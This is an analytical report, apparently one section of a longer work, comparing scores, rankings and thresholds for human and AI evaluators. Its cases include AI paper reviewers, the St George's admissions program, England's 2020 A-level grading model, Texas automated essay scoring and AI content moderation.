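The general proof needs only one fact about the scales. Let f₁ and f₂ be the scores that the two reviewers would give. Both would score A above B, so f₁(A) + f₂(A) > f₁(B) + f₂(B). Rearranging gives

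f₁(A) − f₂(B) > f₁(B) − f₂(A)

The left side is A's lead under the first assignment, and the right side is B's lead under the second. Let g(x) be the rule's chance of choosing a paper that leads by x, where x is negative if the paper is behind. The rule chooses A with probability g(f₁(A) − f₂(B)) under the first assignment and 1 − g(f₁(B) − f₂(A)) under the second. Since g always rises with x, the average of these two probabilities is more than one half.

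The guarantee holds only if papers are assigned to reviewers at random. The argument fails if the generous reviewer always gets the theory papers. Each reviewer must also give a better paper a strictly higher score, which rules out coarse scales on which different papers get the same number. Wang and Shah extend the two-paper result to noisy scores. They also prove that scores beat rankings when each reviewer scores two of many papers and every true order is equally likely beforehand.

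The improvement can be tiny. If reviewer 2 added 100 points instead of 3, the rule would be right only 50.01% of the time. The rule also does worse than comparing scores directly when the reviewers use the same scale. If both gave A a 7 and B a 5, the higher score would always identify the better paper, but the rule would choose it only 83% of the time. Few authors would accept a partly random decision. The result matters because it shows that discarding scores always loses information, even in the situation where rankings look safest.

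When a single AI scores every paper, it uses the same scale for all of them, so f₁ and f₂ are the same function. If a better paper always gets a higher score, sorting by score gives the correct ranking without any comparisons or randomness.

The best argument for having people compare items is that it avoids differences between reviewers. That argument therefore applies to AI only when different models score different papers. Comparison can still make finer distinctions. Direct scoring gave 87 of Huang and Zhou's 232 papers the same top score, so it couldn't have picked the best 20. Asking for scores out of 100, or averaging several runs, may solve that with less computation than comparison.

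### Training models to compare

Training in comparing papers, which general-purpose chat models have not specifically had, may matter more than the choice between scoring and comparing. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on pairs of ICLR papers whose average human scores differed by at least 1.5 points. The model learned first from written examples of comparisons, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for picking the paper with the higher human score. To rank new papers, it compared 5% of the possible pairs using titles and abstracts, and a Bradley–Terry fit combined the results.

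| Method, tested on ICLR 2025 papers | Accuracy | Kappa | AUC | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to compare (7 billion parameters) | 71.9% | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| DeepReview, trained to score (14 billion parameters) | 68.5% | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method with an OpenAI model | 64.4% | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| The same 7-billion-parameter model without training | 59.3% | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

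The small model's comparisons were nearly worthless before training. After training, it beat a scoring model twice its size, although their rank correlations with human scores hardly differed. The gap in kappa may partly reflect the choice of threshold, because Zheng and colleagues fixed their model's acceptance rate at 31.4%, the average for the previous two years. The improvement in AUC is better evidence because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. A decisive test would train one version of the same model to compare papers and another to score them, using the same papers and acceptance rate for both.

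Institutions that need absolute scores might still use comparisons during training, though learning to compare doesn't by itself teach a model what each score means. In *Pair2Score*, Hallaç and Oğul (2026) first trained a small Llama model to pick the better of two student essays for grammar, vocabulary or syntax, and then trained it to give scores. They tested eight versions of the method on each of the three traits, and only 4 of the 24 average results beat a model trained on scores alone. The best version for each trait improved agreement with human scores by less than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

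### Inconsistent preferences

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one underlying order explains all the comparisons, but preferences can form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the model gives all three the same strength and predicts that each has a 50% chance of beating either of the others. It will still rank a wider pool that includes these items, without any warning that some of the preferences are circular.

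*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such circular preferences when GPT-4 Turbo compared answers from different AI systems. They were generally more common when the systems were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found GPT-4o more consistent than a small Llama model. It also found that reasoning before each comparison made judgments more accurate but circular preferences more common.

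Better prompts may not help much. *ELSPR* (2025) cites an earlier test in which six prompts brought only limited improvement, and proposes removing inconsistent preferences from the judge's training data. Absolute scores can't produce a circular ranking, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C.

Comparisons are also subject to position bias. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the first position brought an average advantage of 8.6 points, which was 1.23 times the typical difference that the comparisons were meant to detect. For some systems the advantage was as large as 25 points. Braun and Forell correct for this bias by asking about each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. Randomizing the order takes fewer calls and removes the bias on average, but each paper then needs enough comparisons to appear first about as often as second.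 Training can also help. Before training, Zheng and colleagues' model gave an advantage to papers that tended to come first, but they found no significant effect afterward.

Forced choices can also make trivial differences look important. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to judge pairs of answers repeatedly. The models' scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten on average, yet they still picked winners, and their picks often changed when asked again. This is a serious problem if one comparison decides between two authors, but it is harmless if the analyst collects many comparisons, since a roughly even split correctly indicates that two papers are of similar quality.

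Comparisons may be easier for authors to manipulate than scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that AI judges favor but that don't improve an answer. These changed the preferred answer in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored the answers separately. Part of the difference may arise because a small change in the judge's assessment can reverse a close choice without changing a score on a coarse scale. But near an acceptance threshold, close choices matter most.

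### Using a ranking to direct human attention

Errors of this kind do less damage if the ranking doesn't determine which papers are accepted. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the ranking to choose which papers get an extra human reviewer. Conferences often have reviewers to spare, and an additional opinion is most likely to matter for a borderline paper. People would make every acceptance decision without seeing the ranking.

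GPT-5-mini compared 1,000 ICLR 2025 papers in 40 rounds of random pairs, at a cost of about $120. The resulting ranking had an AUC of 0.708 for predicting ICLR's decisions. The AUC was already 0.652 after five rounds and 0.701 after twenty, so the second half of the budget raised it by only 0.007.

Epstein and colleagues then selected the 30% of papers closest to the expected cut. Of these, 41% were also borderline according to the human reviews, compared with 30% for a random selection. At a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, this method would send about 990 more reviews to borderline papers than random allocation would. The team estimated that an extra review is 2.4 percentage points more likely to change the decision on a borderline paper than on another paper, so the method would change about 24 more decisions.

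Epstein and colleagues count all 24 changed decisions as improvements, though a changed decision can also be a mistake. The uncertainty in the 2.4-point estimate alone means the number of changed decisions could be from about 3 to 45. At the same price per paper, ranking all 30,000 submissions would cost about $3,600, or $150 for each of the 24 changed decisions.

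## Admissions and examinations

Universities and exam authorities fitted algorithms to human decisions long before large language models existed. Unlike most conferences, they let the algorithms make the decisions, and as a result some applicants missed out on interviews and some pupils received lower grades.

### A program that copied its selectors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, who worked at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. He wanted to save his colleagues work and make their choices more consistent. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial on the findings of Britain's Commission for Racial Equality, describes how he studied the way staff chose applicants, then adjusted the program until its scores agreed with theirs. By 1979 its scores had a 90 to 95% correlation with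 the selection panel's gradings, far higher than any AI reviewer has reached with human reviewers. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It then gave women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across the program in use in November 1986. In *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020), he recalls asking the operator to enter the same applicant twice, as a white man and as a non-white woman. The man scored 19, low enough for an interview, while the woman scored 37 and would have been rejected. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination.

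The Commission found that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. That is up to 3% of decisions, and an overall measure of agreement could easily hide these cases. But the school interviewed only about a quarter of applicants, so 60 people equals roughly 12% of the interview places.

The program reproduced the panel's bias and added none of its own, so fitting it more closely to the panel would only have reproduced the discrimination more accurately. Moving the threshold wouldn't have removed the discrimination either, because women and minority applicants would still have ranked below white men with the same qualifications.

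The program did make the discrimination easier to prove, because Collier could demonstrate it by changing two entries on a screen, while a panel's prejudice is spread over many private judgments. The school had missed earlier chances to expose the problem. By Collier's account, a senior committee reviewed the program before its adoption and saw nothing wrong, and a manager told an administrator who raised concerns in 1984 to keep them confidential.

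The Commission recommended that all staff involved in selection find out what such a program contains, and that application forms include a question about ethnicity. A school can't check its acceptance rates by ethnic group without knowing its applicants' ethnicity. St George's looked like one of the better schools even though it discriminated, because about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

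### England's A-level model of 2020

A levels are the exams that most university applicants in England take at 18. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic and asked for grades that followed a similar pattern to other years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how the exams regulator tried to provide them.

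For each subject, teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that people judge relative standing better than absolute standing and that teachers tend to predict grades too generously. For most pupils, the model used only the ranking and took the grades from the school's past results.

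Ofqual works through an invented school with 35 pupils in a subject. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Take the school's grades in the subject for the past three years. Of 89 past pupils, 6.7% got an A*.
2. Work out nationally how A-level grades relate to GCSE results, the exams that pupils take at 16. In the example, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth by GCSE results got an A*, compared with 9.2% in the next tenth.
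3. Use that national relationship to predict grades for the school's past pupils. It predicts 5.2% at A*.
4. Do the same for this year's pupils, whose GCSE results are a little better. It predicts 6.5%.
5. Find the share of pupils with usable GCSE records, in the past or this year, whichever is lower. Here it is 89%.
6. Adjust the school's past results for the change in its intake:

predicted share = past share + r × (prediction for this year − prediction for past years)

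Here r is the share from step 5. For A*, the result is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%. The model then lays the teachers' ranking over the predicted shares, as closely as whole pupils allow:

| Grade | Past share at this grade or better | Predicted share for 2020 | Pupils who get this grade, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 7.9% | 1–3 |
| A | 19.1% | 22.7% | 4–8 |
| B | 42.7% | 47.5% | 9–17 |
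| C | 74.2% | 79.1% | 18–28 |
| D | 88.8% | 92.3% | 29–32 |
| E | 95.5% | 96.9% | 33–34 |
| U | 100% | 100% | 35 |

Finally, the model gave every pupil a notional mark that showed how close they were to the next grade. Exam boards then moved the national grade boundaries until the totals in each subject looked right. So the model matched a distribution twice, once within each school and once across the country.

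The pupil ranked 35th fails because a few of the school's past pupils failed. The calculation does not use that pupil's work, and a pupil's own GCSE results affect the grade only through the school's total.

### Why an able pupil could miss a top grade

Suppose a school has had no A* in a subject for three years. This year it enters 30 pupils, all with GCSE records. Their results resemble those of earlier years, except that one pupil is in the top tenth nationally where the school would normally have had someone from the sixth tenth. In Ofqual's example subject, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, and 0.2% of those in the sixth. The exceptional pupil therefore raises the school's predicted share of A*s by

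(36.1 − 0.2) / 30 = 1.2 percentage points

In a class of 30, a predicted A* share of 1.2% is about a third of a pupil, which rounds to zero. Although the teachers rank the pupil first, the model gives an A at best, unless the final national adjustment raises the grade. In an exam, a pupil with that record would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of an A*. The model's prediction is reasonable for the school, but rounding it leaves the pupil with almost no chance of an A*.

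The model also made schools' results steadier than they are. If each of 30 pupils has a 20% chance of an A or better, the class will get six on average, and anything from two to ten would be normal, but the model gives six every year. When Ofqual tested the method on GCSE English language, schools' actual results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model's predictions did.

In a normal year, exam boards also use statistical predictions based on past results when they set grade boundaries. But those predictions cover everyone who takes the subject, and senior examiners look at pupils' scripts before settling the boundaries. An outstanding script from a weak school still earns a top grade, because the boundary is national and the mark comes from the script. In 2020 there were no scripts, and the model often copied the past distribution of a single class.

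Ofqual tested the model on data from 2019. The predicted grade was within one grade of the real one for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking, but its tests relied on the assumption that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly. The model's errors also differed from marking errors, because a pupil can ask for a script to be marked again but could not have changed the school's past results by doing good work before results day.

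### Small classes

Three or four past pupils say little about what this year's will achieve, so the model relied on teachers' grades for small classes. It measured size with the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the number of past pupils:

size = 1 / (0.5 / this year's pupils + 0.5 / past pupils)

Pupils received their teachers' grades if the size measure was below 5, the model's statistical prediction if it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between. For example, a class of 8 at a school with 24 past pupils has a size of 12 on this measure, so the teachers' grades get a weight of (15 − 12) / 10 = 30% and the statistical prediction gets 70%.

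Relying on teachers' grades for small classes was statistically sensible, but those grades were generous, so pupils in small classes did better. Ofqual expected this and chose to let the national totals rise rather than make everyone else's grades slightly harsher to compensate. Private schools, which tend to have more small classes, benefited most. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) gives the share of grades at A or above by type of school. The last column shows the grades pupils received after the government and Ofqual abandoned the model.

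| Type of school | 2019 exams | 2020 model | 2020 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Academies (state-funded) | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Sixth form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Further education colleges | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |

Classes too small for the model to be used at all explain only part of the rise at private schools. They accounted for about 8% of private-school entries, and 59.7% of those entries got an A or above. Without them, the share of private-school entries getting an A or above under the model would have been 47.7%, still well above the 2019 share. Classes that received a blend of the two grades probably explain some of the rest.

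The gap between private schools and sixth form colleges grew from 21 to 27 percentage points under the model, and to 29 when the model was abandoned. Ofqual points out that private schools have more pupils near the top of the scale, so any general rise in grades will show up most there. Ofqual also analysed individual pupils and found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged groups in either set of grades.

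### From the model to teachers' grades

When schools received their results on 13 August, 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than those teachers had submitted, 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher. Because most pupils take several A levels, a larger share of pupils, about two thirds, had at least one grade lowered. Four days later, Ofqual announced that every pupil would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the grade issued on 13 August.

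That solved one problem and created the other. The share of A* grades in 2019 had been 7.7%, and on teachers' grades it was 13.9%. In 2021 the government cancelled exams again, and this time no statistical model adjusted the teachers' grades. The share of A-level grades in England at A or above went as follows:

| Year | How pupils got their grades | A or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
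| 2020 | Statistical model (withdrawn) | 27.6% |
| 2020 | The higher of the model's grade and the teachers' | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams, with generous grade boundaries | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams, close to the 2019 standard | 26.5% |

The teachers may have been honest and still predicted grades that were too high. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. If ten pupils each have an even chance of an A or a B, about five will get As, but a teacher who pictures each of them on a good day will predict ten. Each prediction is defensible, but together they are far too high. Checking the overall rate can catch this kind of error, which judging each pupil separately will miss.

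The model failed because it had too little evidence about individual pupils, even though it kept the national total within 2.4 percentage points of 2019. The teachers knew their pupils but failed because they had no common scale and nothing limited their totals. In normal exam years, England had both common evidence about each pupil and a check on the total.

Ofqual brought grades back down in two steps. When exams returned in 2022, it aimed for results about midway between those of 2019 and 2021. In 2023 it returned close to the 2019 standard, with some protection so that a typical pupil would have the same chance of a given grade as before the pandemic, even if their work was slightly weaker because of the disruption. The 2022 target was pure rate matching. Ofqual chose the midpoint to spread the loss across year groups, not because anyone thought it was the correct standard for an A.

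### Tests for automated essay scoring

Exam boards that use machines to mark essays have a more developed way of checking them than conferences do. Many rely on criteria from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), whose *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* proposes limits for the difference between machine and human scores:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Agreement between machine and human (quadratic weighted kappa) | At least 0.70 |
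| Loss compared with agreement between two humans | At most 0.10 |
| Difference in mean scores, all pupils | At most 0.15 standard deviations |
| Difference in mean scores, any subgroup | At most 0.10 standard deviations |

Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for chance, like Cohen's kappa, but weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. High agreement requires reasonably good ordering, and the limits on mean scores directly test whether scores are at the right level.

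Many AI reviewers differ from human reviewers by more than those limits allow. In the study across research communities, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.5 points higher than human reviewers' scores, a difference of about 1.65 standard deviations, or eleven times the limit. Even a permitted difference can matter near a pass mark. If half of pupils would pass under human marking and scores follow a normal curve, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations lowers the pass rate to 44% or raises it to 56%.

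The criteria also use human scores as the reference, which weakens the subgroup limit. That limit applies to the difference between the machine's average score for a subgroup, such as women, and the human average for the same subgroup. If the human markers are prejudiced and the machine reproduces their scores exactly, the difference is zero, so the St George's program would probably have passed. Williamson and colleagues ask for other evidence too, including how scores relate to independent measures and what consequences they have for subgroups. An institution that checks only the numerical limits omits the evidence most likely to expose a case like St George's.

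### The dispute over Texas essay scores

Texas has used automated scoring on its state tests (STAAR) since December 2023. The engine, which isn't a chatbot, measures features of a pupil's writing, such as grammar, sentence variety and meaning, and predicts the score human markers would give. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state built it from 3,000 human-scored responses and expected to hire fewer than 2,000 temporary markers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before.

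Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes how the state combined the engine with human markers in reading and language arts. The engine scored 9.7 million responses, and people also marked about 28% of them without seeing its score. Where a person marked a response, the human score counted. Responses went to people for three reasons:

- Random selection, for just under 10% of responses.
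- Unusual content, such as many words that the engine hadn't met before.
- Low confidence, meaning that the engine's score seemed unlikely to match a human one.

The random selection matters most for checking the engine because it shows how the engine performs on ordinary responses, not just on those that are hard for it to score. The agency also used part of it to retrain the engine while the tests were still under way, so that scores would reflect how pupils were writing and how people were marking that spring. Retraining keeps the engine's scores close to those of the human markers, but if the markers became harsher or more generous from one year to the next, the engine's scores would shift with theirs and the two would still agree.

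The agency applied limits from Williamson and colleagues, and every question met them on the random sample. Some of the responses in that sample were also used to retrain the engine, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, though the agency set aside 15% of the retraining data for a separate check.

The dispute began with the first round. According to *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, an article by the teachers' union Texas AFT, roughly 8 in 10 essays in the autumn English II exam got zero points. The previous spring, when people marked everything, about a quarter did. The agency's explanation was that many pupils who take the exam in autumn are retaking it after a low result.

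Retakers could explain the jump only if they made up most of the autumn candidates. If a quarter of first-time candidates scored zero, as in the spring, at least 73% of the autumn candidates must have been retakers, even if every retaker scored zero. If only 90% of retakers scored zero, that share rises to 85%. Comparing with earlier years doesn't settle whether retakers caused the jump, because a redesign of the test and its marking scheme had also changed essay scores (Texas Education Agency, 2024). The best evidence would be human scores for a random sample of the same autumn essays.

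School districts have since asked for humans to re-mark tests. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that Dallas submitted over 5,000 tests and about a third came back with higher scores. In Arlington, 38 schools received higher scores in December 2025, and some schools' overall ratings rose by a full letter grade.

These results are weaker evidence against the engine than they seem. Districts have good reason to submit tests whose scores look too low, and those tests will include more than their share of unlucky results. Many of the scores would rise on a second reading even if the engine were no harsher than people. The useful comparison is with tests marked by one person and then re-marked by another. In a court case over the state's school ratings, Judge Scott Brister wrote that re-marking shows whether the machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right,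 according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

That is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the districts. Texas built the engine to reproduce human scores. If people consistently gave a random set of responses higher marks than the engine did, the engine would be failing at that task, even if its marks were more accurate.

A further correction in 2026 raised the scores of about 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams reviewed, and nine schools and five districts got better ratings, the Texas Tribune reported. The changes concerned very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, none of which the engine had graded.

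### AI readers in university admissions

Virginia Tech made AI a formal part of its application essay review for the 2025–26 admissions round. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale. Now one person and an AI model do, and a second person reads the essay if their scores differ by more than two points. The university uses the AI score to check the human score and leaves admission decisions to people.

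This is a much safer arrangement than the one at St George's, but the AI's leniency still matters, because it determines which human scores get a second look. Suppose the difference between the AI's score and the human's follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points:

| AI's average score compared with the human's | Essays reread because the AI was higher | Essays reread because the AI was lower |
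|---|---|---|
| The same | 9% | 9% |
| 1 point higher | 25% | 2% |

If the AI is one point too generous, the university will reread many essays that the human reader may have underrated and hardly any that the reader may have overrated. Scores would tend to rise, even though a person assigned every one of them. Staff can spot this by counting how many reread essays the AI scored higher than the reader did and how many it scored lower. If the counts are very uneven, the university can subtract a constant from the AI's scores before comparing them with the reader's.

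Errors that the two readers share are harder to find. If the AI learned from the scores of past readers who undervalued a certain kind of applicant or essay, the AI and the human reader may agree on a score that is too low, and nobody will check it. Texas has people score a random share of responses, whatever the engine's confidence. A university could have a second person read a random sample of the essays on which the first reader and the AI agreed. To detect a prejudice that all its readers share, it would also need Collier's test, which changes only the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity.

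## Content moderation

Universities and exam boards assess everyone who applies or sits an exam, but the human moderators of a social media platform see only a small share of posts, mostly ones that users have reported or software has flagged. Nearly all the other posts are harmless, and the platform has no quota of removals.

The evaluator also has the reverse task of finding posts that break the rules rather than items that qualify. A post stays up unless its score reaches the threshold, so a lenient evaluator removes too little and a harsh one removes too much. The relevant base rate is the share of posts that break the rules, which platforms call prevalence.

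### What a removal rate measures

A platform could adjust an AI moderator until it removes posts as often as human moderators have. But the human removal rate depends on which posts the moderators reviewed. If users report few threats in some language, moderators will remove few, however many are posted.

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. About 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's rules. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Depending on what the researchers controlled for, a hateful tweet was 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than an ordinary one, while a scam was 29 points more likely to. Twitter's removal rate would therefore have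 been a nearly meaningless target for a hate speech detector.

Bluesky, a smaller platform, also misses many violations. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,000 random posts by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe under Bluesky's policy. Bluesky's own moderation service had labelled under 1%. The researchers also reviewed 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. An AI moderator calibrated to Bluesky's labelling rate would have to leave most violations up.

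### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1,000 break its rules. A classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. It makes 950 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so under 9% of its flags are right. It classifies 99.0% of all posts correctly, which is lower than the 99.9% the platform would get by removing nothing.

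The same classifier would be right in 99% of its flags on a test set where half of the posts broke the rules. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but here harmless posts outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless posts produces more false flags than there are violations.

A stricter threshold prevents most wrong removals but misses more violations. The table below assumes that scores for violating and harmless posts are normally distributed with equal variance, as in the 1,000-paper example, but that their averages are 3.97 points apart instead of 1.

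| Where the platform sets the threshold | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Violations missed | Share of removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It flags 1% of harmless posts | 950 | 9,990 | 50 | 9% |
| It flags 0.1% of harmless posts | 811 | 999 | 189 | 45% |
| Removals match prevalence (1,000) | 704 | 296 | 296 | 70% |
| It flags 0.01% of harmless posts | 600 | 100 | 400 | 86% |
| Removals match a past human total of 300 | 297 | 3 | 703 | 99% |

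Matching the removal rate to prevalence always produces equal numbers of the two kinds of error. But the platform would have to know the prevalence already, and there is no reason to assume that a missed death threat is exactly as bad as a wrongly deleted joke. The cost-based rule described earlier instead gives each kind of violation its own threshold. The last row assumes that moderators removed only 300 posts in the past because users reported so few. An AI that matched that number would miss 70% of the violations, even though nearly all of its removals would be correct.

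Real classifiers are much worse than this at separating hate speech from other posts. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which any system caught most hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1, which gave a plain yes or no, caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but very few of its flags were right. Many of the wrong flags were offensive tweets that didn't attack a protected group. The best-scoring systems had an average precision (the share of flags that are right, averaged over all levels of strictness) of 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. A random ordering would get about 0.003. Some of the variation between languages may come from how common hate speech was in each, since average precision falls as hate speech gets rarer.

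Those systems still ranked tweets well, placing about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets, that group would contain 32,000, of which around 1,450 would be hateful. Deleting the whole group would be indefensible, since more than 95% of it is not hate speech, but a moderator who starts there will find hate speech about 16 times as often as one who reads tweets at random.

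Staffing limits how many posts moderators can read, but not how many they can remove. A platform with a fixed number of moderators can send them the highest-scoring posts without considering the scores' absolute values, as a conference can when it accepts a fixed number of top-ranked papers. In simulations by Tonneau and colleagues, the staffing that Twitter's owners reported in 2023 would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

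### Language models as moderators

Older AI reviewers of papers mostly erred towards acceptance, but AI moderators have flagged both too much and too little, and sometimes the same model has done both. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared LLMs with crowd workers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compared four chatbots with human annotators on Bengali social media posts. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to spot unsafe chatbot conversations, using the model's built-in rules.

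| Study | Content | Flagged by people | Flagged by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Vance | News comments (toxic) | 7.6% | Claude Haiku 5.5: 22%; Claude Sonnet 5.5: 27% |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Random Bluesky posts (unsafe) | 2.7% | Llama Guard 4: 11.5% |
| | Posts that Bluesky had labelled (unsafe) | 83.7% | Llama Guard 4: 47.6% |
| *MultiSoc-4D* | 500 Bengali posts (hateful) | 9.2% | Claude: 5.2%; Gemini: 2.2%; Grok: 2.0%; ChatGPT: 1.8% |

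Llama Guard flagged too many ordinary posts and too few harmful ones, so changing its threshold could not fix both errors. The Bengali result may reflect the language, the wording of the task or the four models, and a sample with only 46 hateful posts is too small to separate these causes.

Yue and Vance traced much of the over-flagging of news comments to the word "you". Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%. The pattern was just as strong among comments that no worker had marked as toxic or insulting, and changing only the pronouns in harmless replies deep in a thread lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28% to 20%. These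 results suggest that Haiku was reacting to the pronouns themselves, not just to rudeness that the crowd had missed.

The researchers then tried rate matching by having Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagging only the top 7.6%. About 37% of the flags were right, up from about 22% when Haiku made its own yes-or-no decisions, but the share of toxic comments it caught fell from 65% to 37%. At the matched rate, all seven LLMs in the study still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. People who reply to each other would therefore lose more harmless comments than people who don't, even though the total number of removals would look right.

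Clearer rules helped more on Bluesky. When Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models only the names and short definitions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging and improved the balance of errors. With the full policy, 55% of Gemini 3.5's flags on random posts were right, and it caught 67% of the violations. For GPT-5.6, the figures were 31% and 58%. By these figures, Gemini flagged about 3% of posts and GPT-5.6 about 5%, compared with 2.7% for people. The random sample contained only 27 violations, so these figures are uncertain.

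The type of violation matters too. Many disagreements between two of the open-weight models concerned rudeness, which one model classified as a violation and the other as an exception. Two of the researchers reviewed those cases and agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time, so an "error" in this category may mostly reflect a difference of opinion. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), adding cues about the topic changed how often older models flagged harmless statements. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested content that advertisers want to avoid and found that Gemini models caught more violations than GPT-4o but raised more false alarms. Human reviewers were more accurate than either.

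### When violations become rarer

Human labels are an unstable reference because people's standards can shift as the things they are looking for become rarer. Harvard Gazette's *We solved the problem! Now let's unsolve it* describes 2018 experiments by David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. Volunteers looked at thousands of dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rarer, and to object to innocuous research proposals when unethical ones became rarer. In the dot experiments, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and offered them money to resist it.

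If moderators behave the same way, a platform that halves its abuse may see its removal rate hardly fall, because moderators have started removing milder posts. An AI matched to that rate would do the same. Gilbert points out that changing the threshold is sometimes right. An emergency doctor should make a patient with a broken arm wait when gunshot victims fill the ward, but not on a quiet Sunday. But a radiologist shouldn't start calling healthy tissue a tumour because tumours have become rare. Choosing which posts moderators read first is like the doctor's problem, while deciding whether a post breaks a published rule is closer to the radiologist's.

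Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People who look for something uncommon, such as a cancerous cell, often become too reluctant to report it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each decision if they were right. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people who got such feedback reported fewer lesions as the disease became rarer. Without it, they widened the category slightly, though the change could have been due to chance. In a mammography task described in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, feedback that exaggerated missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer.

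Moderators can't get feedback on every decision, because nobody would need them if the right answers were already known. *When experience does not promote expertise* makes the same point about people who check identity documents. Moderators do get feedback from appeals, but these reveal wrongful removals and almost never missed violations, which could push moderators towards removing too little. A platform can balance this by slipping posts with agreed answers into the queue, including some clear violations.

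No study appears to have directly tested whether a language model widens a category as it reads a stream of posts. The nearest evidence is in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* and comes from a simpler AI model that learns from a sequence of examples. As one category became rarer, this model put ambiguous items into the more common category, while people did the reverse. Scoring each post in a separate request rules the effect out, unless the platform retrains the model on recent human decisions. The batch test described earlier can check a model that reads many posts in one session, by placing the same borderline posts among many violations and then among few.

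### Judges that keep their own standard

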